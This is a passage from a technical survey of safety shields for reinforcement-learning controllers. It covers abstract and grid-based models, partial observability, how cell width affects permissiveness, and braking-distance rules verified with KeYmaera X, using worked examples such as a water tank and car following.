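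Modelling a smaller fragment also takes less data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate only the probabilities relevant to safety, and they need only a simulator of the fragment to collect samples.

### How AlwaysSafe learns

AlwaysSafe gives the agent an exact abstract model of safety and lets it learn everything else. It computes the agent's whole policy instead of filtering the choices of an arbitrary learner, so it isn't a shield in the strict sense. It limits only the expected cost, so the cost of a single episode can exceed the limit.

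The algorithm solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. Its main unknowns $y_t(s,a)$ are the probabilities that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. Adding them up over merged states gives the corresponding probabilities $z_t(g,a)$ for the abstract model. The program maximises the estimated reward, subject to the known abstract transition probabilities and the constraint

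$$\sum_{t,g,a} z_t(g,a)\,\bar C(g,a)\leq\hat c,$$

where $\bar C$ is the cost in the abstract model.

The solution yields two policies. The abstract policy uses only the safety-relevant variables and always stays within the limit, but it can't react to anything that affects only the reward. The detailed policy can react to such things, but its safety depends on transition probabilities that the agent is still learning.

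Simão and colleagues illustrate this with a small example that amounts to choosing an action in one of two rooms. The agent enters the first room with probability $p=0.9$ and the second otherwise. In both rooms, action $a$ has a safety cost of 1 and action $b$ has none. In the first room only $a$ earns a reward of 1, and in the second only $b$ does. The limit on the expected cost is 0.1.

The abstract model merges the two rooms because their costs are the same. The best abstract policy takes $a$ with probability 0.1 and earns 0.18 on average. The best detailed policy takes $a$ with probability $1/9$ in the first room and always takes $b$ in the second. It earns 0.2 on average, at an expected cost of $0.9\times 1/9=0.1$. But if the agent assumes $p$ is 0.8, it will take $a$ in the first room with probability 0.125, and the expected cost rises to 0.1125.

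AlwaysSafe therefore computes the detailed policy's worst expected cost over all models that fit the data so far. If this cost exceeds $\hat c$, the algorithm repeats the optimisation with a tighter limit. If no limit works, it runs the abstract policy for the next episode and gathers more data. Simão and colleagues prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within $\hat c$.

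The experiments compared AlwaysSafe with OptCMDP, an algorithm that starts without a model and assumes the most favourable one that fits its data. In a three-state task with six steps per episode, moving to the next state had a cost of 1 and earned a reward that depended on the state, and the limit on total cost was 3. OptCMDP exceeded the limit, while AlwaysSafe stayed within it and reached the highest reward it allowed. AlwaysSafe did the same in the two-room task, but there it ran the abstract policy in every episode without repeated tightening and exceeded the limit without the worst-case test.

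In a third task, the agent had to walk past a cliff on a 4-by-6 grid. OptCMDP exceeded the cost limit for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe never did and also lost less reward during learning. But the cost in this task depended on both coordinates, so the designers couldn't leave anything out of the model. AlwaysSafe therefore had the complete transition model from the start, a large advantage over OptCMDP, which had to learn it.

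### Seeds that contain only a transition graph

A model can leave out all the probabilities and keep only the transition graph. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a model can support a shield even when the agent can't observe its exact state, a setting modelled as a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

The shield keeps track of the belief support, the set of all states in which the agent might be. After each action $a$ and observation $z$, it replaces the set $B$ with

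$$B'=\{s' : \text{some } s\in B \text{ can lead to } s' \text{ under } a, \text{ and } s' \text{ can produce } z\}.$$

It then solves the safety game on these sets instead of on single states.

Suppose a robot moves one or two cells to the right each time it takes the action "right", and it can't tell which. After one move from cell 1, it is in cell 2 or 3. A second move could take it to cell 3, 4 or 5. If cell 5 is a trap, the shield blocks the second move, even if the robot is in cell 2 and would be safe. The shield can be built without knowing how often the robot moves two cells.

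Carr and colleagues prove that an over-approximation of the graph is enough to avoid bad states here too. If the shield must also preserve the agent's ability to reach a goal with probability 1, the graph has to be exact. Suppose a door sometimes opens in the model but never in reality. The shield may then let the agent enter a room from which it can never reach the goal.

The experiments used six small grid tasks with 37 to 5,976 states, and each shield took between 2 seconds and about 3 minutes to compute. In two of the conditions, the researchers removed the shield after 1,000 training episodes. They either switched it off suddenly or applied it with a probability that gradually fell to zero. The violations below are averages over the six tasks for a learning algorithm called REINFORCE, with 5,000 training episodes and at most one violation per episode:

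| Condition | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

An agent that has always had a shield has little reason to learn which actions are dangerous. Switching the shield off gradually lets the agent occasionally experience the penalty for an unsafe action while the shield still prevents most accidents. This method is suitable only where occasional violations are tolerable. Carr and colleagues suggest it when the shield is too cautious.

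The shield also sped up learning in most tasks. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. The shield helped less in a task about evading a faster robot, where an agent acting at random reached the exit in 8% of episodes with the shield and about 1% without it. An unshielded agent learned better when given the belief support as an extra input, but it still wasn't safe.

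Like any absolute shield, this one guards against unlikely failures as strictly as likely ones. In *Refuel*, another of the six tasks, a rover must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. The shield sends the rover back to recharge whenever a series of unlucky moves could leave it stranded. In very short episodes, the unshielded rover earned more because it often reached the goal in fewer than 13 steps by risking an empty battery.

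*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In TaxiNet, a benchmark for steering a taxiing aircraft from camera images, shielding by belief supports found no safe starting point. Shields that also used probabilities left the agent some safe behaviour, because they could distinguish a state with probability 0.49 from one with probability 0.0001.

Belief supports also take a lot of computation, since a model with $n$ states has up to $2^n-1$ of them. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all the local shields allow it. Each local model includes the states just across its border but nothing that happens after the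 agent reaches them. The neighbouring part's shield must therefore have a safe action for every way the agent can enter.

On a task with 10,368 states, the compositional method reduced the computation time from 1,510 to 213 seconds. On the largest task whose size they list, with 49,235 states, it took 4,601 seconds, while the standard method ran out of time. They say the compositional method handles tasks two orders of magnitude larger, but the listed sizes support a factor of about five. Agents with either kind of shield had no violations. During training, agents with local shields completed 75% of the runs successfully, compared with 90% for those with a single shield. After training, both reached 95%.

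### When the battery matters after all

All of these methods depend on correctly judging what affects safety. In the cart example, the designer dropped the battery charge because the speed didn't depend on it. Suppose instead that the cart brakes electrically. Each braking step lowers its speed by 2 cells per step when the charge is good, but only by 1 when it is low. The cart then moves forward by its new speed.

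At speed 4, a well-charged cart moves 2 cells and then stops, so it can safely start braking 3 cells from the wall. A cart with a low charge moves $3+2+1=6$ cells before it stops, so it must start braking at least 7 cells away. If the designer measured the brakes with a full battery, the shield will let the cart get as close as 3 cells from the wall at speed 4. If the charge is then low, the first braking step takes the cart into the wall, so a runtime check of the model would detect the error too late.

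The criterion of Simão and colleagues rules out this omission. Two states with the same distance and speed but different charges have the same immediate safety cost, but braking leads to speed 2 from one and speed 3 from the other. The ancestor construction also keeps the charge if the designer lists it as a parent of the speed, but drops it if the designer doesn't know that the charge affects the speed. The same mistake would leave a transition out of a graph-only seed, so the guarantee of Carr and colleagues wouldn't hold either.

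Data collected without recording the charge may not reveal the danger. Suppose the charge is low on 5% of trips, and the designer concludes that each braking step is weak with probability 0.05. A cart that starts braking 6 cells from the wall at speed 4 crashes only if three steps in a row are weak. In the model, the probability of this is $0.05^3$, or about 0.01%. But a low charge lasts for the whole stop, so the real probability is 5%, which is 400 times as high. It could rise further if the agent learns to save time by recharging less often.

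The designer can repair the model by keeping the battery charge in it, which raises the number of states from 100 to 1,000, or to 200 if the model distinguishes only "low" and "good" charge. Alternatively, the model can omit the charge and allow for either strong or weak braking at every step. The shield is then safe again, but it makes the cart keep 7 cells away from the wall at speed 4 even when the battery is full.

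## How coarse the division of states can be

The cart model in the previous section had 20 distances and 5 speeds, but a real cart's distance and speed can also fall between those values. The safety game needs a finite number of states, so designers divide continuous variables into ranges. Each range merges states that may behave differently. As the ranges get wider, the shield blocks more safe actions, and at some width no shield exists.

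### From continuous states to cells

The most common division is a rectangular grid. The designer cuts each variable into intervals of equal width, and a cell combines one interval from each variable, such as a distance of 10 to 12 metres and a speed of 4 to 5 metres per second. A program then works out the moves between cells:

$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \iff \text{some state in } C \text{ can lead to some state in } C' \text{ under action } a.$$

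The program solves the safety game as before, with the cells as its states. At the start, a cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe. The finished shield looks up the cell that contains the current state and allows the actions found safe for that cell.

Every real step corresponds to a move between cells, so the grid meets the one-step condition of Reissig and colleagues, with the cell as the observation. The shield is therefore safe on the real system, as long as the program has found all the moves.

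Each move on the grid is possible for at least one state in the cell, but there may be no state that can follow a whole sequence of moves. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. A point circles the origin at a constant distance, and a round obstacle sits in the middle, so a point that starts outside the obstacle never touches it. On a grid of 16 square cells, however, the obstacle overlaps the central cells, and some states in the neighbouring cells move into the central ones. The program therefore removes the neighbouring cells, then the cells that lead to them, until no safe cell remains.

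### The water tank in coarser cells

For the water tank with levels in whole litres, the shield allows opening the valve at levels up to 93 and closing it at level 4 and above. Merging the levels into cells of 5 litres (1–5, 6–10 and so on up to 96–99) gives 20 cells.

In one second the level rises by at most 2 litres or falls by at most 1. Both are less than the width of a cell, so the level crosses at most one boundary in that time. It stays in its cell or moves up to the next one when the valve is open, and stays or moves down one when the valve is closed. The tank can overflow if the valve is open while the level is in the highest cell, and can run dry if the valve is closed while the level is in the lowest.

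Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the model, the level can cross one cell boundary each second, so it can rise by three cells. If there are $M$ cells, numbered from the bottom, the shield can allow opening in cell $k$ only if $k+3\leq M$. Closing can lower the level by three cells, so the shield can allow it only if $k-3\geq 1$. With 20 cells, the shield can allow opening up to cell 17, which ends at level 85, and closing from cell 4 upward, which begins at level 16.

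The same rule gives the limits for wider cells:

| Width of a cell | Number of cells | Opening allowed up to level | Closing allowed from level | Safe choices kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 99 | 93 | 4 | 100% |
| 5 litres | 20 | 85 | 16 | 93% |
| 10 litres | 10 | 70 | 31 | 83% |
| About 25 litres | 4 | 25 | 76 | 52% |
| 33 litres | 3 | No shield | No shield | 0% |

The last column covers the moments when the valve is free to switch. At each of the 99 levels and in either valve position, the agent can switch the valve or leave it, which makes 396 choices. Of these, 384 are truly safe.

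With four cells (1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–99), the shield allows opening only in the lowest cell and closing only in the highest. It also blocks leaving the valve closed in the lowest cell or open in the highest. The tank has to fill to at least 76 litres, drain to 25 or less, and fill again. Exactly one action remains in every situation, so the agent can't learn an economical pattern.

With three cells, opening would require $k\leq 0$ and closing $k\geq 4$, so the agent can never safely switch the valve. In the model, an open valve can eventually overflow the tank and a closed one can empty it, so leaving the valve alone forever is also unsafe and the winning region is empty.

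Part of the loss is unavoidable when the shield receives only the cell, not the exact level. With 10-litre cells, levels 91 to 93 share a cell with levels 94 to 99, from which opening is dangerous, so any safe shield has to block opening at all of them. The shield also blocks opening between 71 and 90, but only because of spurious behaviour in the model. There, the level can move from the cell 71–80 to 81–90, then to 91–99, and then overflow. Each move is possible from the top of its cell, but the whole sequence would require a rise of at least 20 litres in three seconds, and the real tank can rise by only 6 in that time.

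### Choosing the width

In effect, the model rounds the level up to the top of its cell after every step. If the real system can move a distance $d$ per step and the cells have width $w$, the model can move up to $\lceil d/w\rceil\cdot w$ per step, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With an inflow of 2 litres per second, the model's tank can fill at five times the real rate with 10-litre cells and 12.5 times the real rate with 25-litre cells.

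So the width of a cell has to be compared with how far the level can move in one step, as well as with the size of the tank. Ten litres is only a tenth of the tank, but five times the distance the level can move in one step. A designer can narrow the cells or lengthen the steps. If the program computes the effect of opening the valve over all three seconds at once, the level rises by at most 6 litres, which crosses at most one boundary between 10-litre cells. Opening is then allowed up to level 90 and closing from level 11. Even three cells are enough, with opening allowed up to 66 and closing from 34.

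Narrower cells don't always preserve more safe choices. With 12-litre cells, the tank has nine cells, the last of which covers only levels 97 to 99, and the shield allows opening up to level 72. With 11-litre cells there are also nine, but the sixth ends at level 66, which lowers the limit for opening to 66. The shield does allow closing from a slightly lower level, 34 instead of 37. Overall, it keeps 308 of the 384 safe choices with 11-litre cells, compared with 318 with 12-litre cells.

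A finer grid is certain to be at least as permissive as the old one only if it subdivides the old cells, as 5-litre cells subdivide 10-litre ones. Any move from a new cell then ends in part of a cell that the old cell could already reach, so every action that was safe on the old grid is still safe on the new one. A designer who wants to improve a grid step by step should therefore split cells and keep the existing boundaries.

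Splitting cells increases their number much faster when there are several variables. Halving the cell width in every direction doubles the number of cells for a tank with one variable, but multiplies it by 8 for a system with three variables and by 64 for one with six.

### Grids for systems that move and jump

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) builds grid shields for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. Its main example is a bouncing ball that loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, a player can choose to hit the ball downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. The shield has to keep the ball from ever coming to rest, and the agent tries to use as few hits as possible.

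They also tested three other systems: a car that follows another car, an industrial oil pump, and a circuit that converts 10 volts to 15. In all three, a grid with hundreds of thousands of cells could be too coarse to find any safe way to behave from the starting state:

| System | Cells in a grid with no safe start | Cells in a finer grid with a shield | Time to compute the finer grid's shield |
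|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 190,000 | 1.5 million | 13 to 36 minutes |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 1.1 million | 32 minutes to 5.4 hours |
| Voltage converter | 310,000 | 1.7 million | 4 to 18 minutes |

For the car and the pump, the finer grid had cells half as wide. As with the tank, a modest change in cell width determined whether there was a usable shield. The times vary because the researchers tried different levels of precision when computing the moves.

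### Sampled moves and guaranteed moves

A program has to consider infinitely many states to find every move out of a cell. Exact formulas can do this for simple systems, but no algorithm can always give the right answer for general systems that combine motion and jumps. Brorholt and colleagues therefore used sampling, with $n$ evenly spaced points along each side of a cell, giving $n^2$ points for the ball's height and velocity. They simulated one step from each point, and if at least one simulation ended in another cell, the program added that move to the game. Where the outcome was random, they also sampled the random values or used the worst one.

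The sampled game can lack moves that the real system can make, so the safety proof doesn't apply. With cells 0.02 wide and $n=2$, tests of the ball's shield found an unsafe run. With $n=4$, they found none in a million episodes in which an agent chose at random among the actions the shield allowed. The researchers also simulated steps from 100 million random states to check for missing moves. For cells up to 1 wide, the game with three points per side ($n=3$) included more than 99% of the observed moves. They suggest that the shields still work without the missing moves because the grid is already conservative.

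One can also compute a set guaranteed to contain every outcome, instead of sampling them. The researchers did this for the ball with the program JuliaReach and obtained a shield that was safe by construction. The computation took 41 hours for 3.6 million cells, compared with 19 minutes for sampling with $n=4$. The computed sets also include outcomes that can't happen, which adds more spurious moves. On the grid with cells 0.02 wide, where sampling had produced a shield, JuliaReach couldn't establish that a safe strategy existed. On the finer grid, it also failed with time steps of 0.002 instead of 0.001, after running for more than 24 hours.

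Sampling can only leave moves out, so if the sampled game has no safe start, the exact game on the same grid has none either. The failures in the table above are therefore reliable. A sampled success is weaker evidence. For the voltage converter's coarse grid, the program found a shield in 41 seconds with $n=2$, but found no safe start with $n=3$ or $n=4$. The $n=2$ shield existed only because the program had missed some moves. It still passed the tests without a violation, so the missing moves may have been spurious, but this hasn't been proven.

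A later tool, *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), automates the method. Designers describe a system in the modelling language of Uppaal, a program for verifying timed systems, and the tool computes a shield from that description. It draws random outcomes from the simulator instead of covering them systematically, so it can miss rare ones. Designers can repeat the draws, and the researchers used 20 per sampled state for the voltage converter.

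Designers also have to decide what happens at the edge of the grid. The ball's grid covers heights up to 11 metres and speeds up to 13 metres per second, but a real ball can exceed both. The tool can treat leaving the grid as an error, as always safe, or as always unsafe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already moving fast. If it counts as safe, the shield is more permissive but offers no protection against dangers beyond the edge. Leaving a variable out of the grid carries a similar risk, because the tool keeps that variable at its initial value. For the cart in the previous section, the tool would simulate every stop with the model's initial battery charge.

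### Changing the coordinates

A grid works badly when the system moves diagonally across its cells. In the example of the circling point, the orbits and the obstacle's edge are round, but the cells are square. In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues instead describe the point by its angle and its distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so the point stays in the same row of cells, and the program only has to remove the cells that overlap the obstacle.

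The method needs a function $f$ that converts an original state into the new coordinates. To find the moves out of a cell, the program

1. converts the cell back into the original coordinates,
2. computes where the original system can go from there, and
3. converts the results into the new coordinates and records which cells they fall in.

At runtime, the shield converts the current state with $f$ and looks up its cell. The researchers prove that this shield is safe on the original system if the program finds all the moves. In their experiments they sampled the moves, so the proof doesn't apply there.

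For the bouncing ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which for a ball of 1 kilogram is $E=9.81\,p+\tfrac12 v^2$ at height $p$ and velocity $v$. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air. On a grid of heights and velocities, however, the environment can pick the lowest and slowest state in each new cell, so the ball in the model can lose energy every 0.1 seconds without touching anything. Using a grid of energies and velocities prevents this.

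The new grid had 25 energy intervals and 26 velocity intervals:

| System | Original grid | Time | Transformed grid | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 cells | 161 seconds | 27,300 cells | 10 seconds |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 cells | 19 minutes | 650 cells | 1.3 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 900 cells | 0.5 seconds | 400 cells | 0.2 seconds |

The researchers chose the grid sizes by eye so that the safe regions in each pair looked similar. Neither shield allowed everything that the other did. For the satellite, the original grid excluded a large area around the central obstacle, although flying straight ahead is safe there. The transformed grid excluded little more than the obstacle itself. This also affected the learner's reward, which was 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.50 with the transformed one.

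The conversion has to preserve the information that matters for safety. Energy and height together determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, and when the researchers tried this pair, the program marked every cell unsafe.

The pole had no obvious constant quantity like energy, so they looked for suitable coordinates by experiment. A grid of 20 by 20 cells for the pole's angle and its rate of rotation left no safe cell. They therefore stopped the backward computation after three steps, when the remaining cells still showed the rough shape of the safe region, a curved band. They fitted a cubic curve to the middle of the band and replaced the rate of rotation with the distance from that curve. In the new coordinates, 20 by 20 cells were enough.

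A shield may need a fine grid while it is being computed but not afterwards. The 2025 tool by Brorholt and colleagues merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger rectangles. It reduced a shield for the ball from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 rectangles without changing which actions the shield allowed. The computation couldn't have started with those rectangles, because their boundaries were unknown until the program had solved the game on the fine grid.

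### Obstacles that appear at runtime

Grid size matters more when a shield has to change while the system is running. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, studied a mobile robot that sees obstacles only within a small square around it. Their program computes moves conservatively, so the grid includes every move the robot can actually make, and the resulting shields are safe by construction.

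Before the robot starts, the program computes a shield for each cell that an obstacle might occupy. At each step, it combines the shields for the visible obstacles, because even the coarsest grid has 400 possible positions, and preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles in advance would require $2^{400}$ computations. The program keeps the actions that all of the shields allow, then removes states in which no action is left, along with any actions that could lead there. The removal is needed because a state can have a safe action for each obstacle separately but none that is safe for all of them. The combined shield also treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, so the robot never relies on space it hasn't seen.

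For two of the three grids the researchers tried, preparation took about 3 minutes with position cells 0.10 wide and 19 minutes with cells 0.06 wide. The robot moves at most 0.05 per step, including disturbances. By the rounding formula above, the robot in the model can move along an axis up to twice as fast as the real one with the wider cells, and up to 1.2 times as fast with the narrower cells.

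Combining the prepared shields was up to five times as fast as computing a new one at each step, with the greatest advantage on the finest grid. It still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. The modelled robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so a delay of seconds would be too long for real-time control. In some simulations the robot also got stuck. The shields are maximally permissive only for the grid used, and Corsi and colleagues note that shields for a finer grid could allow more actions but would take longer to compute.

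### Measuring permissiveness

The simplest way to compare two shields is to check whether one allows everything the other does. Often neither does, as with the 11-litre and 12-litre cells, so the comparison needs a numerical measure. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, use the average number of transitions that a strategy blocks, optionally weighting some more than others. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) assigns penalties to blocked actions and looks for sets of allowed actions that restrict the controller as little as possible while every way of choosing among them still meets the requirement.

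Weights matter because a simple count of the safe choices a shield keeps can be misleading. The tank shield with four cells keeps 52% of them but leaves the agent no freedom. The shield with 5-litre cells keeps 93% but never allows closing the valve below level 16, so the agent can't keep the tank at around 10 litres, even if that is the most economical pattern.

Counting how often a shield overrides the agent is a poor way to measure the shield's effect on the agent's costs. In the car-following experiment, Brorholt and colleagues added a shield to an agent that had already learned, and varied how the shield replaced unsafe actions. Compared with choosing replacements at random, choosing them to minimise interventions led to 15% fewer interventions but 4% higher costs. Choosing them to minimise costs led to 5% lower costs but 29% more interventions. An agent that had trained with the shield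 from the start had 39% lower costs.

None of these measures can show what share of the truly safe actions a shield keeps unless the exact shield is known, and designers use a grid because they can't compute the exact shield. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for monotone systems, in which a higher state, input or disturbance never leads to a lower next state. It computes two models on the same grid. The pessimistic model treats every state as if it were at the top corner of its cell, and the optimistic model treats it as if it were at the bottom corner. If a controller works in the pessimistic model, it also works on the real system. If no controller works even in the optimistic model, none exists for the real system, and a finer grid won't help. The requirement must also be one-sided, meaning that lower values are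 never worse, so the method applies to a tank that must not overflow but not to one that must also not run dry.

The gap between the two models limits how much the grid can be costing. To control this gap, the designer needs bounds $\alpha_{ij}$ on how strongly the current value of variable $j$ affects the next value of variable $i$. If the cells have widths $\eta_j$ and

$$\varepsilon_i \geq \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\eta_j,$$

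the coarseness costs no more than an extra disturbance of up to $\varepsilon_i$ per step, plus a slack of one cell width in the requirement. Saoud and colleagues tested this on a car that follows another one. The next distance depends on both the current distance and the speed, each with a bound of 1. Cells of 0.25 metres by 0.25 metres per second therefore give $\varepsilon=0.25+0.25=0.5$ for the distance.

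With a grid of 20 by 14 cells, the pessimistic model's safe region was clearly smaller than the true one, and the optimistic model's was larger. The researchers could calculate the true region exactly for this system. With 280 by 60 cells, the pessimistic region almost matched it. The finer grid had 60 times as many cells, spread evenly, so it also subdivided areas where the two coarse models already agreed.

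*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) avoids some of this waste. Its algorithm computes lower and upper bounds for every cell, then splits only the cells that the bounds leave undecided, halving each along its longest side. It recomputes the bounds and repeats the process until the undecided cells are smaller than a chosen size. These splits depend only on the model, so the designer can make them before the system produces any data.

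## Shields from physical bounds

A grid shield stores its decisions cell by cell. If the motion is simple enough, a designer can instead describe the safe region with a formula, which avoids the rounding that makes coarse grid shields so conservative. The designer starts from the equations of motion and a few worst-case limits, such as the weakest braking a car can be relied on to deliver.

### The braking rule

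Suppose a car drives at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes slow it by at least $B$ metres per second every second. It needs at most $v^2/(2B)$ metres to stop, so the rule is

$$\text{gap} > \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

At 20 m/s, the gap must exceed 40 m if $B$ is 5 m/s², and 50 m if $B$ is 4 m/s². *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses this inequality as the core of a safety proof. While the car brakes at $B$, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so a car that satisfies the inequality can always keep satisfying it by braking. The inequality therefore describes the winning region directly, without cells.

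A shield has to judge actions, and an agent can't revise its choice instantly. Suppose it picks an acceleration $a$ and may have to wait up to $T$ seconds before choosing again. By then the car has travelled $vT+\tfrac12aT^2$ and has speed $v+aT$, and it must still be able to stop. The shield therefore allows $a$ only if

$$\text{gap} > vT+\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}.$$

It is enough to check the end of the interval, because the margin never grows during it. (If the car would come to rest within $T$ seconds, the shield uses the stopping distance at $a$ instead.) For a car at 20 m/s with $T=1$, the test gives these limits:

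| Next action | Gap needed if $B=5$ | Gap needed if $B=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 69.4 m | 81.5 m |
| Keep the same speed | 60 m | 70 m |
| Brake at $B$ | 40 m | 50 m |

With a gap of 65 m, the first car may keep its speed but not accelerate. The second has to brake.

If the obstacle is another moving car, the designer needs two braking limits, a minimum for the agent's car, which is behind, and a maximum for the car in front. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, and the limits are 5 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The front car can stop in 25 m, while the rear car may need 40 m. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 15 m if it brakes at once, or 35 m if it first keeps its speed for a second.

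### Proving the rule

To prove such a rule, designers can write the system as a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations. With $x$ for the gap, the car approaching the stationary obstacle becomes

$$\big(a:=*;\ \ ?\,\text{safe}(a);\ \ t:=0;\ \ \{x'=-v,\ v'=a,\ t'=1\ \&\ v\geq 0\wedge t\leq T\}\big)^*$$

The program picks any acceleration $a$ and discards the run if $a$ fails the test $\text{safe}(a)$, which is the inequality above. The car then moves according to the equations in braces for at most $T$ seconds. The star means that these steps repeat any number of times. Platzer (2019) explains in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that arbitrary choices can represent what designers don't know, such as when another driver will brake, and decisions they prefer to leave open.

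Differential dynamic logic is a language for statements about such programs. The formula $P\rightarrow[\alpha]Q$ means that if $P$ holds at the start, $Q$ holds after every possible run of $\alpha$. Here $P$ is the braking rule together with $v\geq 0$, and $Q$ is $x>0$. Because the number of repetitions is arbitrary, the formula covers drives of any length.

The proof is by induction and needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after each round of the loop and implies safety. The braking rule meets all three requirements. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, breaks the formula down into statements about real numbers. A program can decide these statements in principle, but complicated ones can take very long.

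Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a rule of this kind for a car that follows another on a highway. KeYmaera X checked the main proof in under a minute. The result holds for all values of the bounds, so if the brakes turn out to be weaker than expected, the designer only has to change a number, whereas a grid shield would have to be recomputed. However, someone usually has to help find the invariant, while solving a safety game finds the safe region automatically.

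### Two checks while the system runs

A proof about a hybrid program applies to a real car only if the car behaves like the program. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives two runtime checks from the program and proves them correct.

The controller monitor receives the current state and the proposed action, and passes if the program could have chosen that action. In the example, this is the test $\text{safe}(a)$. The model monitor compares the states before and after a step, and passes if the program could have produced that motion. If $v^+$ and $x^+$ are the new speed and gap after $t$ seconds, it checks that

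$$v^+=v+at,\qquad x^+=x-vt-\tfrac12at^2,\qquad 0\leq t\leq T.$$

As long as every step passes both checks, the proof applies to what the car has actually done.

If the agent brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, its speed should be 15 m/s after one second. A reading of 16 m/s fails the check because the brakes delivered only 4 m/s². A reading of 14 m/s also fails, though stronger braking does no harm here. The designer can avoid this false alarm by letting the program brake at any rate within a range.

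In a similar example from Platzer, a hybrid program models a bouncing ball that keeps all its speed at each bounce, and KeYmaera X proves that the ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball loses speed and so violates both monitors, yet it stays below the starting height. When a model monitor fails, the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe.

The two monitors also differ in timing. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out, a computer can discard a bad control decision before it reaches the motors or brakes, but it can detect a model violation only after its physical effects appear.

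### A neural network on the highway

Prebet and colleagues tested their rule on a neural network that could brake, keep its speed or accelerate in a highway simulator. The network had learned to drive with full-strength brakes among cars that rarely braked hard. The researchers then made the car in front perform emergency stops and limited the network's car to the weakest braking in the specification. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all of which began in the proven safe region.

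One version of the shield replaced each unsafe action with a fallback, and the other picked the allowed action that the network rated highest. Neither version crashed in any run, and both raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5.

The network also improved with harder training, in which cars began an emergency stop with 15% probability at each step. It then had no crashes in 1,000 runs. But a verification program still found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour that random tests had missed, and simulations started from these regions led to thousands of crashes.

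The proof assumes that braking always slows the car, but this was not true in the simulator's original setting. There, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s. The researchers switched to a setting in which braking always slows the car. Reissig and colleagues' relation rules out this kind of mismatch between an action's name and its effect.

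The simulator also deviated from the model so often that the full model monitor would have failed in most states. The chosen method applies its shield only while the model monitor passes, so the shield would rarely have been active. The researchers therefore replaced the monitor with a weaker check that the current state was in the safe region. In some simulated crashes, even an emergency stop did not help, contrary to the proof. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes, which disappeared when the researchers made the step finer.

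### What cautious bounds cost

A designer who isn't sure of a limit can assume a worse one, at the cost of permissiveness. The water tank shows how much. If the model assumes that the level can rise by up to $I$ litres per second, opening the valve for three seconds can add $3I$ litres. The shield can therefore allow opening only up to level $99-3I$. If the real maximum is 2, the effect of overstating it is as follows:

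| Assumed maximum inflow | Opening allowed up to level | Safe choices kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 litres per second | 93 | 100% |
| 3 | 90 | 99% |
| 10 | 69 | 92% |
| 20 | 39 | 81% |
| 32 | 3 | 69% |
| 33 | No shield | 0% |

As before, the last column counts the choices available when the valve is free to switch. Each additional litre per second of assumed inflow removes 4 of the 384 safe choices. Assuming five times the real inflow lowers the limit for opening the valve to 69, almost the same as using 10-litre cells, which lower it to 70.

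The loss is gradual at first. With a bound of 32, the agent can still refill the tank, but only after letting it drain to 3 litres. With a bound of 33, opening could overflow the tank even from level 1, so the winning region is empty, as it was with three cells.

The three-second rule makes this worse because it multiplies any excess in the bound by three. If the agent could close the valve again after one second, opening would be allowed up to level $99-I$, and a shield would exist for bounds up to 98. A designer who can't get a better bound may instead be able to shorten how long each action commits the system.

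### Checking each step online

A program can also check the agent's actions against a cautious motion model while the system runs, instead of proving a formula beforehand. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) takes this approach with Dyna-Q, a learning algorithm that supplements real experience with simulated steps from a model.

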